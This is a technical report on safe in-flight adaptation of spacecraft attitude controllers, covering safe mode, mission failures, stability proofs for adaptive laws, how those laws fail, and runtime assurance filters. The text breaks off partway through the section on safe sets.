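# Safe online adaptation of spacecraft controllers in unanticipated conditions

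## Why spacecraft controllers may need to change in flight, and why trials are dangerous

A spacecraft controller is the software that turns measured motion into commands to the wheels, magnetic coils or thrusters that move the vehicle. Engineers write and test it on the ground for one vehicle, with a known mass, known working parts and a list of faults they consider likely. In flight, the design may no longer fit if a wheel seizes, a tank leaks, or the magnetic field around a planet differs from the onboard model. An unanticipated condition is a fault or environment that engineers did not design, train or test the controller for. Online adaptation is any change that onboard software makes to the controller's behaviour during flight in response to sensor measurements.

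By late 2026, neural network controllers had flown in orbit with weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that engineers had fixed on the ground. There is no established method for verifying a controller that keeps learning in orbit. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sequence of tests for AI-based control but does not cover continuous learning in orbit. The obvious way to test a new control strategy is to try it, but there is usually only one spacecraft to try it on.

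### The control loop

A spacecraft's attitude is its orientation. The loop that controls it typically repeats several times a second. Star trackers photograph the sky and match it to a catalogue, and gyroscopes measure how fast the spacecraft is rotating. Gyroscopes drift, and star trackers can lose the stars during a fast turn, so an estimator combines their readings to estimate attitude and rotation rate. The controller compares this estimate with the desired attitude and computes a torque to reduce the difference.

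Actuators then supply the torque. A reaction wheel is a wheel inside the spacecraft. When a motor accelerates it in one direction, the spacecraft turns in the other. A magnetorquer is a coil that pushes against a planet's magnetic field, and thrusters expel gas. The spacecraft turns, the sensors take new readings, and the loop repeats. Hobbs and colleagues place this loop at the bottom of a stack, below layers that choose the mission's tasks, plan a path and issue target attitudes, so a fault in a wheel disrupts every layer above it.

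A single axis is enough to show what damage does. Let J be the body's moment of inertia, θ the pointing error and θ̇ its rate of change, and let the controller command a torque u = −kθ − cθ̇, with fixed gains k and c. If the actuators deliver a fraction b of the commanded torque, the motion obeys

Jθ̈ + bcθ̇ + bkθ = 0.

With b = 1, the gains work as intended. With b = 0.5, the response speed and damping ratio both fall by about 30%, and the spacecraft swings further past its target. This degradation is often tolerable. If b is negative because a sign is wrong somewhere between the command and the motor, the same gains make the error grow exponentially.

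Some faults cannot be fixed by changing a controller's gains. *MPC for underactuated spacecraft control with a Lyapunov supervised physics-informed neural network* (2026) deals with spacecraft that have reduced control over their rotation because of actuator failures or design choices. One remedy it describes is to use an outside force, such as the pressure of sunlight, to recover control about all three axes. Operators did roughly this to keep the Kepler telescope working after two of its reaction wheels failed. This remedy requires a different control strategy, which people or software must devise after launch.

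### Fault protection and safe mode

Spacecraft already carry fault protection, a set of onboard checks and responses that detect faults and limit their effects. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes the version on Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft that repeatedly flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. When the software can trace a fault to one subsystem, it makes a limited correction and the mission continues. A critical fault is a persistent fault that immediately threatens the mission and that nobody identified in advance or diagnosed in flight. The spacecraft enters one of three safe modes when it detects any of nine conditions, including low battery charge, overheating and going too long without a command from Earth. Because all nine are symptoms, the spacecraft can respond even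 if its designers did not foresee the cause.

Safe mode is a minimal state that maintains power and communication while the spacecraft waits for help from the ground. *Self-Aid in Space* (Braun, 2016), an article for the US Air Force Safety Center, describes a typical entry into safe mode. When its attitude drifts past a preset limit, the spacecraft switches to a simpler control mode, with fewer rules or less hardware, that keeps the solar panels pointed towards the Sun. It then turns off equipment, starting with the least critical, but never turns off the command receiver. A NASA handbook of software rules requires the resulting state to keep temperature and orientation stable, generate more power than it uses, and leave the radio link usable. According to the handbook, this state must typically last 14 days without help.

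Spacecraft often enter safe mode. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) uses a database of 240 such events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, and most of these were interruptions that the missions survived. The usual design has known limits. Jones and colleagues point out that the standard failure analysis considers one component at a time, so it misses combinations of failures. *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* (Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues, 2025), a project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), adds that current systems traditionally tolerate a single fault, and that entering safe mode unnecessarily reduces mission performance. Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues propose instead that the spacecraft diagnose the fault on board and continue with whatever still works.

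Safe mode is also a controller, and it can be wrong. Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million probe meant to map water on the Moon, went silent a day after its launch in February 2025. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) traces part of the loss to a sign error in the values that safe mode used to point the solar arrays. According to NPR (2026), the arrays ended up pointing 180 degrees away from the Sun. The error had the same effect as a negative b in the equation above, though the mechanism was different. Fault protection then made the problem worse. Its threshold for excess voltage was too low, so it responded four times to an overvoltage that had not happened, and a bug in the response left the safe mode commands running when they should have stopped. The two sets of array commands conflicted, and the computer rebooted. A specialist had corrected the voltage threshold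 before launch, but the correction was never added to the software. The board thought the team could have recovered from any one of these problems, given enough time.

### When the ground can help

People on the ground resolve most spacecraft faults by working out what happened and sending new commands. Pujari and colleagues count several sources of delay in this process: the wait for the next scheduled contact, the investigation, the preparation of a fix, human delays and the travel time of the command. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. A satellite in low Earth orbit has almost no signal delay, but it may pass over a given ground station for only about ten minutes at a time.

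Some events leave no time for such a wait. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere, so it is often over before its first signal reaches Earth. The last metres of a docking leave little time for a diagnosis. Parker Solar Probe is out of contact during many of its passes by the Sun, when a pointing error could expose unprotected parts to direct sunlight. Under the NASA rules, when the ground cannot intervene and the mission depends on the outcome, fault protection must try to complete the activity instead of abandoning it.

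Missions have left such moments to software before. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues, 2024) lists Deep Space 1's autonomous flyby tracking in 1999, Deep Impact's final guidance in 2005 and the landings of several Mars rovers. In each case the software relied on models that experts had prepared on the ground. Agia and colleagues expect that approach to fall short at distant bodies whose surroundings nobody has characterised.

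If nothing urgent is due and the safe state is stable, waiting is usually better. Braun recommends that a satellite in safe mode "do nothing and await orders", arguing that no recovery software can anticipate every contingency and that the software may be the source of the problem.

This advice worked for the Mars orbiter MAVEN. In February 2022 its computer stopped receiving data from both units that measure its rotation. The spacecraft rebooted, but the problem remained, so it switched to its backup computer (CosmoQuest, *Another Mars Spacecraft Survives Safe Mode*, 2022). It stayed in safe mode while engineers built a way for it to navigate by the stars, and NASA (2022) reported its return to normal operations on 28 May. Having an onboard program try out new controls during those months would have put at risk a spacecraft that was in no immediate danger.

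MAVEN was in safe mode again when it came out from behind Mars on 6 December 2025, and this time it did not recover. According to Astronomy's *NASA fails to reestablish contact, decommissions MAVEN* (2026), recovered fragments of telemetry showed it spinning at about 2.7 revolutions per minute. The panels could not charge the batteries, which ran down over several hours. Engineers sent commands for weeks without receiving a signal, until Mars passed behind the Sun. Exame's *Nasa depende de sondas de até 25 anos para explorar Marte* (2026) reported that NASA had still not made the cause public in late October 2026, so nobody can yet tell whether a different controller would have saved the spacecraft. But a rescue planned on Earth would have taken longer than the hours the batteries lasted.

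### Four ways to change the behaviour

A controller's behaviour can change after launch in four ways, which differ in who or what makes the change and how much engineers can check beforehand.

**An update made on the ground.** People study the telemetry, write new software or settings, test them and send them up, as MAVEN's team did in 2022. This is the standard for judging the other three options, although it is not online adaptation because people on Earth make the decision. It allows the most scrutiny and takes the longest. It also carries risks. *NASA/ESA's SOHO Mission Interruption* (1998) found nothing wrong on board the SOHO solar observatory before contact was lost during a planned series of manoeuvres and reconfigurations.

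**An adaptive control law.** This is a controller with a fixed structure whose gains or model parameters change in flight by a set formula. In the single-axis example, the software could hold an estimate b̂ of the actuators' effectiveness and correct it continuously:

rate of change of b̂ = γ × (measured acceleration − predicted acceleration) × u,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the body accelerates less than the model predicts, b̂ falls and the controller asks for more torque to compensate. Engineers know the formula before launch and can analyse it mathematically. They have also decided in advance what can vary. A law that estimates b will not discover a bent solar panel.

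A frozen network, whose weights stay as engineers set them before use, can infer a new condition if its inputs include recent history. If the network receives the last few seconds of commands and the rotation that followed, a weak wheel produces different inputs from a healthy one, so the network can respond differently. Engineers train for this by varying masses, noise and faults in simulation, which is called domain randomisation. A network that receives only the present state lacks this way of telling a weak wheel from a healthy one. With or without this history, the software that flies is exactly the software that engineers tested, and identical inputs give identical outputs.

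**Online learning** changes a learned model, or a neural network's weights, during flight. *Learning-Based Adaptive MPC for Magnetorquer-Only Satellite Attitude Control* (2026) tests this in simulation. The controller turns a satellite with magnetic coils alone, so it needs a good model of the surrounding magnetic field. The researchers trained a network on a simple field, like that of a bar magnet, and then put the simulated satellite in orbit around Uranus, whose field is far more irregular. With the network fixed, 19% of runs succeeded, compared with 80% when the software updated the network's last layer in flight. Because only the last layer changes, the method is somewhat like an adaptive control law, but it counts as online learning because it adjusts a learned model.

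That result is a good argument for learning, but one run in five still failed. Hobbs and colleagues note that training a controller on board necessarily limits how much it can be tested before use. Safety would then depend heavily on runtime assurance, meaning onboard mechanisms that check a controller's commands and intervene when a limit is near, and on watchdogs, monitors that predict when a learned controller is about to perform badly.

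### Why trial and error can end the mission

A laboratory robot can fall a hundred times while its engineers adjust the software. Hobbs and colleagues accept that such iteration may be tolerable on Earth but call space "significantly less forgiving of mistakes". Most spacecraft have no second copy, and nobody can reach them to make repairs. Most importantly, a spacecraft can enter some states from which it cannot recover.

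A bad command can expel propellant that cannot be recovered. Errors that cut off solar power leave a little more time for correction. Agia and colleagues describe a design for a small asteroid explorer with two 40 watt-hour batteries. If it drew 40 watts with its panels turned away from the Sun, full batteries would last two hours, whereas a safe state is supposed to last 14 days. If the antenna turns away from Earth, the spacecraft may be unable to receive the commands that would turn it back.

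Spin combines several of these dangers. A spacecraft with a moment of inertia of 1,000 kg m², turning at MAVEN's 2.7 revolutions per minute, has about 280 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum. A wheel able to store 50 could absorb less than a fifth of that. The thrusters have to remove the rest, which they can do only if they have enough fuel and the controller is right about the direction of the spin. The Japanese telescope Hitomi broke up in 2016 after its control system tried to stop a rotation that did not exist and, as SpaceNews reported, made the telescope spin. In 1997 an unplanned thruster firing set NASA's Lewis satellite turning at 2 revolutions per minute, as the journalist Tim Furniss reported, and its panels could no longer recharge the batteries. NASA's investigators blamed a technically flawed safe mode.

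The safe set is the set of states from which a vehicle can still avoid damage with the control it has. A fault usually shrinks this set. A turn that was harmless with four reaction wheels may be unrecoverable with two, and the software may not yet be able to identify those turns accurately.

The software has to move the vehicle to learn about it, so caution alone does not solve this problem. In the formula for b̂, a command of u = 0 leaves the estimate unchanged. Small commands are safer, but sensor noise can hide their effect. A controller that adapts after damage therefore has to experiment to some degree when its margin is smallest and its model is least accurate.

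Engineers can experiment more safely in a simulator, but a simulator never matches the vehicle exactly, a difference they call the gap between simulation and reality. A controller that works on modelled physics can fail on real hardware because of friction, delays, sensor noise or actuator limits that the model left out. The gap is wide for attitude control even when the spacecraft is healthy. Dennehy (2023), in *Best Practices for the Design, Development, and Operation*, a NASA guide to spacecraft guidance and control, explains that gravity on the ground severely limits realistic tests, so engineers rely on simulation to an extraordinary degree. Making the model more detailed does not always help. Agia and colleagues warn that a very accurate model may need quantities that no onboard sensor can measure, or more computing power than the spacecraft has.

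An unanticipated fault suddenly widens the gap between the simulator and the spacecraft. The simulator still describes the undamaged vehicle until someone infers the damage from telemetry and adds it to the model. The ground team can do this given enough time, but the controller on a spacecraft with two hours of battery left has to act on the old model or correct it in flight.

### How little a few successes prove

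Suppose a new controller works the first ten times. If each trial is independent and fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the run of successes must be so long that a controller with a 1% failure rate would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That requires 299 trials without a failure, or 473 if one fails. Ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, and a single successful trial provides almost no information about the rate.

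Hobbs and colleagues tested their neural network controller before it flew on a small satellite, in an orbital trial that drew on research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, ten with the flight processor connected to a simulator, and eight with real attitude control hardware added. The simulation tests far exceed the 299 mark, but they cover only the simulated vehicle. Eight hardware tests, even if all had succeeded, would be compatible with a failure rate of 31%. The tests were meant to find mistakes, and the processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of target attitudes and showed that commands were coming too often for the spacecraft to settle between them.

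Adaptation makes the arithmetic harder to apply. Trials on one damaged spacecraft share the same hardware and the same fault, so they are not independent samples of a wider range of spacecraft or faults. With online learning, the controller changes between trial 1 and trial 200, so earlier successes are only partly evidence about the current version. And 299 successes against faults drawn from a list support a claim only about the faults on that list, which by definition excludes unanticipated conditions.

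Hobbs and colleagues call the practical result a "trust gap," in which engineers do not trust autonomous systems enough to test them extensively but have no grounds for trust without such tests.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single kind of evidence closes that gap, so the case for any adaptive controller has to draw on several. A mathematical proof can establish that the error stays within bounds for every vehicle and fault that satisfies its assumptions, including cases nobody has simulated, but it cannot establish that the damaged spacecraft satisfies them. Simulation can show how often a controller fails across thousands of modelled faults and which faults cause it to fail, but the real spacecraft may behave differently from the model.

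Laboratory tests narrow the gap gradually. Running the software on the flight processor shows whether it is fast enough, and using real wheels and sensors introduces delays and imperfections. An air bearing floats a test vehicle on a thin film of gas so that it can rotate almost without friction. Engineers can also introduce faults deliberately, though Hobbs and colleagues had not yet done so in their hardware tests. Aircraft and rocket flights can show whether adaptation helps a real vehicle in motion. In these flights, air supplies much of the force, and an aircraft may have a pilot ready to take over.

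The least risky way to test a controller in orbit is shadow mode, in which the software runs on live flight data and engineers record its commands without executing them. Because the spacecraft never follows the commands, engineers cannot observe their effects. They can in a trial where the controller operates the spacecraft, but the results cover only one spacecraft, usually a healthy one, in the conditions of that day.

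Unlike designed tests, mission histories include faults that nobody planned. They show which surprises occur, how quickly a spacecraft can become unrecoverable, and what its operators managed to do in response. Each fault happened once, with the controller that was on board, so a history is much better evidence that adaptation was needed than that a particular adaptive controller would have worked.

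## What stability proofs show about adaptive control laws

Arguments for an adaptive control law usually start with a stability proof, which shows that the vehicle's error stays bounded or goes to zero. The simplest example takes a few lines of algebra and already includes most of the ways these laws fail.

### One law in full

Let x be an error that the controller should bring to zero and u its command. The motion obeys

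x′ = ax + u,

where the prime marks a rate of change and a is a constant that nobody has measured. If a is positive, the error grows unless the controller acts. An engineer who knew a would choose u = −(k + a)x with some positive k, which leaves x′ = −kx, a steady decay. Without that knowledge, the controller uses an estimate â and adjusts it in flight:

u = −(k + â)x, with â′ = γx².

The estimate rises while there is any error, and γ sets how fast. Substituting the command into the equation of motion gives x′ = −(k + â − a)x.

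The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and that the motion can never increase, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Here it combines the error in the state with the error in the estimate:

V = x²/2 + (â − a)²/(2γ).

Its rate of change is

V′ = xx′ + (â − a)â′/γ = −(k + â − a)x² + (â − a)x² = −kx².

The adaptation formula γx² is chosen so that the terms containing the unknown a cancel. Because V cannot rise, x and â both stay bounded. V falls at the rate kx² but never goes below zero, so the integral of x² over all time is finite. Since the error x changes smoothly, it must then go to zero. As it does, â stops changing, but the proof does not show that â approaches a.

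Take a = 3, k = 1 and γ = 1, and start with x = 1 and â = 0.

| Time | Error x | Estimate â | Error if â stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 3.48 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 4.23 | 55 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 4.24 | 403 |

The equations have an exact solution in which x² + (â − 2)² stays at 5. The error x more than doubles before it falls. It still goes to zero, even though the estimate â settles at 2 + √5, or about 4.24, which is 41% too high.

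The theorem holds for any positive γ, but how the error reaches zero depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.01, the error climbs to 20 before it falls. With γ = 100, the error barely exceeds 1, but the estimate ends above 12, four times the true value. A vehicle that breaks at an error of 5 would be lost with the slower adaptation at γ = 0.01, even though the stability proof is valid.

### The same law with the actuator reversed

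Now suppose that someone has wired the actuator backwards, so that x′ = ax − u. The controller is unchanged, and the motion becomes

x′ = (a + k + â)x.

The old Lyapunov function now changes at the rate V′ = (k + 2â)x², which is positive. The error raises the estimate, the larger estimate raises the gain, and the larger gain makes the error grow faster. With the same starting values, the error in these equations reaches infinity at about t = 0.53. A fixed-gain controller with the same reversed wiring would have multiplied the error by about 8 by then, leaving more time to notice the problem.

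The first proof is correct for any value of *a*, but it assumes that the actuator's direction is known. A stability proof covers only the unknowns in its equations, and these rarely include a sign error like the one in Lunar Trailblazer's safe mode.

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, note that the standard adaptive laws require the sign of the actuator's gain to be known. Without it, the function V used in the stability proof is no longer a Lyapunov function. They credit Nussbaum with removing this requirement in 1983. A Nussbaum controller swings its gain between positive and negative values, further each time, until one direction works. On a spacecraft, the actuator would push the wrong way for a while, possibly hard. Annaswamy and Fradkov warn that some extensions of this kind lose robustness because they rely on high gains.

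### Attitude control with unknown inertia

A spacecraft's inertia changes when it burns fuel or when a panel fails to unfold. The equation of rotation is

Jω′ = −ω × Jω + u,

where ω is the rotation rate, u the torque and J the inertia matrix, which contains six independent numbers. The equation looks much harder than the scalar one, because the rotation rate appears twice in one term. But J enters every term linearly, and *Composite Adaptive Control for Anti-Unwinding Attitude Maneuvers* (2021) calls this the crucial fact that lets adaptive control work here.

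The designer stacks the six numbers in a vector θ and collects all the terms that need them as Yθ, where the software can compute the matrix Y from measurements and the commanded motion. Let s be the error in rotation rate plus a multiple of the pointing error. The control law is then

u = Yθ̂ − Ks, with θ̂′ = −ΓYᵀs,

where K and Γ are positive gain matrices. Take V as half of sᵀJs plus a weighted square of the estimation error. The unknown terms cancel as before, leaving V′ = −sᵀKs, so s goes to zero and the pointing error follows it.

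Slotine and Di Benedetto published an adaptive attitude law of this family in 1990. In 1998 Ahmed, Coppola and Bernstein proved that a spacecraft could track any smooth commanded attitude even if its inertia was unknown. Later versions of such theorems still rely on substantial assumptions. *Robust Adaptive Geometric Tracking Controls on SO(3)* (2011), which applies its law to a small drone, proves that the pointing and rate errors go to zero if there is no disturbance and the designer knows upper and lower bounds on the inertia. The inertia estimate stays bounded but need not converge to the true value.

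According to *Composite Adaptive Control for Anti-Unwinding Attitude Maneuvers*, the usual adaptive laws make the tracking errors converge but do not make the whole loop, including the estimates, asymptotically stable. This leaves them fragile when the motion carries too little information.

### Persistent excitation

The condition for learning the true values is called persistent excitation. Let φ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the definition: there must be a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

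∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrated from t to t + T,

where I is the identity matrix. At any single instant, a measurement reveals only one combination of the parameters. Over each window, the motion has to vary enough to separate them all, and it has to keep doing so. A spacecraft that only ever turns about one axis learns little about its inertia about the other two. *A Novel Four-DOF Lagrangian Approach to Attitude Tracking for Rigid Spacecraft* (2022) needs this condition before its errors, including those in nine estimated parameters, converge exponentially. *Attitude Tracking of Uncertain Flexible Spacecraft Systems Subject to Unknown External Disturbances* (2024) likewise uses it to show that the estimates approach their true values.

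In the scalar example φ is x itself, so excitation requires the running total of x² to keep growing. But the controller drives x to zero, and in the run above the total levels off at 4.24. Good control therefore limits the information available to the estimator, and the only remedy is to move the vehicle on purpose. Ahmed, Coppola and Bernstein did this with periodic commands when they wanted to identify the inertia matrix as well as track. In 1960 Feldbaum gave the name dual control to commands that must balance such probing against caution.

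*Adaptive Controller For Simultaneous Spacecraft Attitude Tracking And Reaction Wheel Fault Detection* (Riano-Rios, Nehma and Tiwari, 2025) proves two theorems about a controller for satellites with damaged reaction wheels. Each wheel has an unknown health number, which is 1 if the wheel delivers its full torque and 0 if it delivers none. The first theorem guarantees that the satellite follows its commanded attitude whether or not the health estimates are correct. The second also guarantees correct estimates, but only after the satellite has moved enough. To check whether it has, the software stores records of past commands and the rotation that followed, combines them in a matrix, and compares the matrix's smallest eigenvalue with a threshold. That eigenvalue measures how much the data reveal about the combination of wheel faults that is hardest to detect.

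The simulated 25 kg satellite collected its data by switching between two orientations about every 12 minutes, and the eigenvalue grew mainly during the turns. In a version with six wheels, two of them dead, the satellite passed the threshold after about 1,500 seconds and stopped sending torque commands to the dead wheels. Without the stored data, the satellite still pointed correctly, but the controller kept sending commands to the dead wheels.

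Storing data replaces persistent excitation with a condition the vehicle has to meet only once, but the stored data describe the spacecraft as it was when the software recorded them. Riano-Rios and colleagues assume that wheel health stays constant during a manoeuvre, so after a second failure the software could be fitting data that no longer describe the vehicle. They also leave external disturbances out of the proof and list them as future work. The method needs enough working wheels to produce torque about all three axes.

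### How these laws fail

Doubts about adaptive control go back at least to 1967, when an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive controller broke up. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, gave the doubts a mathematical form. Their best-known example has a plant that designers would model as 2/(s + 1), a single slow lag. The real plant also has a fast, well-damped response that the model omits:

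2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The model and the real plant behave almost identically when they move slowly. But the model is stable at any feedback gain, while the real plant becomes unstable at gains above about 17. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output lags the command by half a cycle, which has the same effect as reversing the actuator. A reference signal containing that frequency can make the standard adaptive laws raise their gain until the loop becomes unstable.

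On a spacecraft, flexing solar panels, sloshing propellant and computing delays all add lag of this kind. When Rohrs and colleagues published the journal version of the result in 1985, the editor noted that it had spurred discussion for years and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

A disturbance or a noisy sensor can cause the same failure without an unlucky reference signal. In the scalar law, the estimate rises at a rate proportional to the square of the measured error, so positive and negative errors both raise it. With γ = 1, rapid sensor noise of typical size 0.1 adds about 0.01 to the gain per unit of time, or 10 over a thousand units, even while the vehicle sits still and nothing is wrong. A perfectly modelled plant would tolerate this parameter drift for a long time, but a plant with a hidden gain limit of 17 would not.

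Drift can also cause bursts, which Annaswamy and Fradkov describe as a known result of disturbances combined with poor excitation. The parameter estimates wander until the loop is barely stable, and the error suddenly becomes large. The large error provides the missing information, so the estimates recover and the vehicle settles. A long period of good behaviour under an adaptive law is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the estimates may have been drifting towards a burst the whole time.

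Actuator limits cause a different problem. If the actuator in the earlier run with a = 3 cannot exceed 5 units of force, even full force cannot overcome the growth of the error once x passes 5/3, or about 1.67. The safe set is therefore the range below that value. The adaptive controller starts well inside it, at x = 1, but adapts too slowly. When x reaches 1.67, the controller is commanding only about 2.5 units, half of what the actuator could deliver, and the vehicle can no longer recover. Full force at the start would have saved the vehicle, but the controller had not yet adapted enough to command it.

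### Repairs

Projection keeps the estimate inside a range that engineers choose beforehand. If the true value lies in that range, the proof still holds, because stopping â at its upper limit adds a term, −(â − a)x², that is never positive to V′. Projection also keeps drift from raising the gain above a known limit, and NASA's Space Launch System rocket similarly keeps its adaptive gain between fixed bounds. But the range is an assumption about the fault, and an unanticipated condition may put the parameter outside it. If engineers cap â at 1.5 in the scalar example, the total gain cannot exceed 2.5, which is too small to stabilize the system when a is 3, so the error grows forever.

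A dead zone freezes the estimate while the error is small enough to be caused by noise. This stops the drift described above, but the designer has to know how large the noise and disturbances can be, and the law no longer guarantees an error smaller than the dead zone.

Leakage pulls the estimate back towards a chosen value, for instance with â′ = γx² − σâ. This also limits drift, but the controller gradually loses what it has learned. With σ = 0.01 in the same example, the estimate falls from about 4.2 to below 2 in roughly 75 units of time, and the loop becomes unstable again. The error, by then too small to measure, grows undetected for about another hundred units and surges past 1 before the adaptation reduces it. Later surges are smaller, and the error eventually settles near 0.14 instead of zero.

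When an actuator saturates, it delivers less force than the controller commands. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe adaptive laws that treat this difference as a known disturbance, so that they do not adjust parameters to correct for it. The stability guarantee then holds from any starting state only if the plant is stable without control; otherwise, it holds only within some region around the target. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point about unmodelled dynamics and limits on the state.

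These repairs can also make the analysis easier. Nguyen, at NASA's Ames Research Center, modified the standard law so that its behaviour approaches that of a linear system as the adaptation speed grows. Engineers can then apply ordinary stability tests. Nguyen used the Rohrs counterexample as a test case.

### What L1 adaptive control adds

L1 adaptive control is meant to adapt quickly without the dangers of doing so. Cao and Hovakimyan introduced it in 2006, and *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture* claims that the transient response is the same whatever the value of the unknown parameter. In *Safe Learning and Control with L1-Adaptation*, Hovakimyan (2021) describes its parts: a predictor that computes how the vehicle should move, an adaptation law that quickly corrects the estimate when the prediction is wrong, and a low-pass filter that removes the high-frequency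 part of the command before it reaches the actuators. The adaptation speed is meant to determine performance, and the filter is meant to determine robustness, including how much time delay the loop can tolerate.

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argue that the filter makes the adaptation redundant. Their argument is easy to follow in the scalar example. With a filter of speed κ, the command obeys

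u′ = −κ[u + (k + â)x].

The equation of motion says that u = x′ − ax. Substituting this inside the brackets and integrating gives, apart from a constant,

u = −κx − κk∫x dt − κ∫(â − a)x dt.

The first two terms are a proportional-integral (PI) controller, which responds to the present error and to its accumulated past. Engineers have used PI controllers for about a century. Neither gain here depends on a. Ortega and Panteley prove that (â − a)x goes to zero whenever the system stays bounded, so in that case the L1 controller converges to the PI controller. If the PI controller cannot stabilise the plant, the L1 controller cannot either.

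Supporters have two replies. *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture* stresses that the command changes with the unknown parameter, which keeps the response uniform. This is true, but the integral term of a PI controller also adjusts its command to an unknown plant. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), which applies L1 control to electrical networks, gives the better reply. It points out that standard adaptive control also approaches a PI controller when adaptation is fast, and that L1 designs for an unknown actuator gain or for partial measurements remain nonlinear.

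The proof that L1 adaptive control is equivalent to PI control applies when the controller measures the whole state and the actuator gain is known. In that case, anyone proposing L1 for a spacecraft should first show that it beats a well-tuned PI controller. The proof does not cover a damaged wheel, because the damage changes the actuator gain.

### Faults, error bounds and learned controllers

The cancellation in all these proofs depends on the unknowns entering linearly. Most provable neural network laws therefore change only the output layer in flight, because the command is linear in those weights and a quadratic V still works. Annaswamy and Fradkov found very few solutions that adapt the hidden layers. They also describe an open problem that closely matches a damaged spacecraft with a learned controller. A network is trained extensively on one plant, the plant then changes in a way nobody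 anticipated, and no theorem guarantees that the resulting loop stays bounded. They expect the loop to be highly prone to bursts.

Other researchers prove something more modest, namely how far a healthy vehicle can stray. Kumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Real-Time Learning Based Planning for Autonomous Rendezvous in Space*, train a network to imitate an optimal planner that would be too slow to run on board. Their theorem uses contraction, the property that neighbouring trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate α. If the network's command differs from the planner's by at most ε and disturbances are at most d̄, then the distance e between the two trajectories satisfies

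‖e(t)‖ ≤ Ce^(−αt) + (βR/α)(ε + d̄)(1 − e^(−αt)).

Here C depends on the initial difference, β on how strongly commands affect the motion, and R on how distance is measured. The first term decays to zero and the second levels off. An error above the bound means that at least one assumption has failed, so the software can treat it as a fault alarm. The software then uses regression on recent data to estimate how effective the thrusters are, and adjusts the network's last layer to compensate.

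The bound has to be tight to be useful. If an axis delivers only 60% of a full command of 0.02 m/s², the shortfall acts like a disturbance of 0.008 m/s². If the designer has already allowed for disturbances that large, the theorem covers the fault and the alarm may not go off. If the allowance is too small, ordinary disturbances trigger the alarm. In their simulation, Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold by experiment and left use of the theoretical bound to future work. The theorem also assumes a fixed last layer, so it does not prove that the controller is stable after the software changes that layer.

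In *Fault-tolerant Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft*, Stöckner, Roque and colleagues (2025) assume that the failed thrusters are known, including any stuck partly open, and prove that the spacecraft can still follow a path within the limits of the remaining thrusters. If a stuck thruster keeps pushing, the spacecraft rotates so that the push carries it round a small circle, and the controller steers the centre of that circle. The proof accounts for the actuator limits that the classic adaptive laws leave out. However, it applies only once the fault has been identified, and a spacecraft can leave its safe set before then.

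## What safety filters guarantee when the vehicle has changed

A stability proof covers one controller at a time, whereas runtime assurance can check any controller's commands before they reach the wheels or thrusters. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain that this appeals to engineers who want to fly learned controllers because the safety proof doesn't depend on how the controller works, so they can change the controller without proving safety again. But the proof does depend on a model of the vehicle, so it may no longer hold after an unanticipated fault changes the vehicle.

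### Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex design, a primary controller that has not been fully verified normally controls the vehicle. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is close to breaking a limit. If it is, a switch transfers control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. Engineers therefore have to prove only that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, however complicated the primary controller is.

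The primary controller can also be a person. F-16 fighters carry a Simplex system called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

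Simplex also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. An unlatched switch returns it as soon as the vehicle is clear of the limit, but the two controllers may then alternate rapidly and wear out the actuators. A latched switch keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as an operator's approval. Safe mode usually works like a latched switch.

The F-16 system is required not to act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit, for example, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The rule is sensible when a pilot is there to fly, but on a spacecraft it would remove the system's protection just after a failure, when an adaptive controller is most likely to make mistakes.

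### Safe sets and two ways to check them

A monitor has to act well before the vehicle reaches a limit. Suppose a spacecraft must not touch a space station. If it is one metre away, closing at 1 m/s, and can brake at only 0.01 m/s², it still satisfies the constraint but is outside the safe set, because a collision is already certain.

The formal definition uses forward invariance. A set S is forward invariant under a given controller if a vehicle that starts in S stays there:

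x(t₀) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀.
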